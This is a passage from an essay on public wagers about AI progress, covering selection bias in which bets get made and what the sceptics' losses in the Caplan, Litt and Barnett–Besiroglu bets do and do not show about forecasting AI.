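Bettors also choose their opponents and terms. A reader quoted by Econlib (2017) suggested that a long winning streak shows either knowledge of the subject or the judgement to limit the odds. Another said that 14 wins on one subject are more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects. In a 2016 Econlib discussion of Caplan's unbroken record, a third reader told him that someone who wins every bet has probably turned down other bets he could have won. The bets people make are therefore a poor sample of their beliefs, even if every result becomes public.

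Publicity also skews the record, because a sceptic who concedes early, as Litt did, gets more coverage than an optimist who pays $100 because nothing happened. Some optimists may have lost small or private bets that left no public record. AI researchers can lose by expecting too much, as they did against Levy, but that bet is too old to be evidence of how often this happens now.

The sceptics' losses are still informative, because in several cases the sceptics helped write the terms. Barnett and Besiroglu chose all seven milestones and both sets of odds. Caplan picked an exam he had written himself, and Litt kept the right to judge the papers. If they had known how fast AI was improving, they could have asked for harder tasks or better odds. Their mistakes are good evidence that informed people can badly underestimate AI progress, but not good evidence of how often this happens.

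The bets provide less evidence for extrapolation itself. Of the bets decided so far, only Barnett and Besiroglu's had direct trend lines for what they measured. The lines favoured the winners, but for only two of the seven milestones. In the other decided bets, the winners relied on a general expectation of fast progress, related tests or a low estimate of the task's difficulty.
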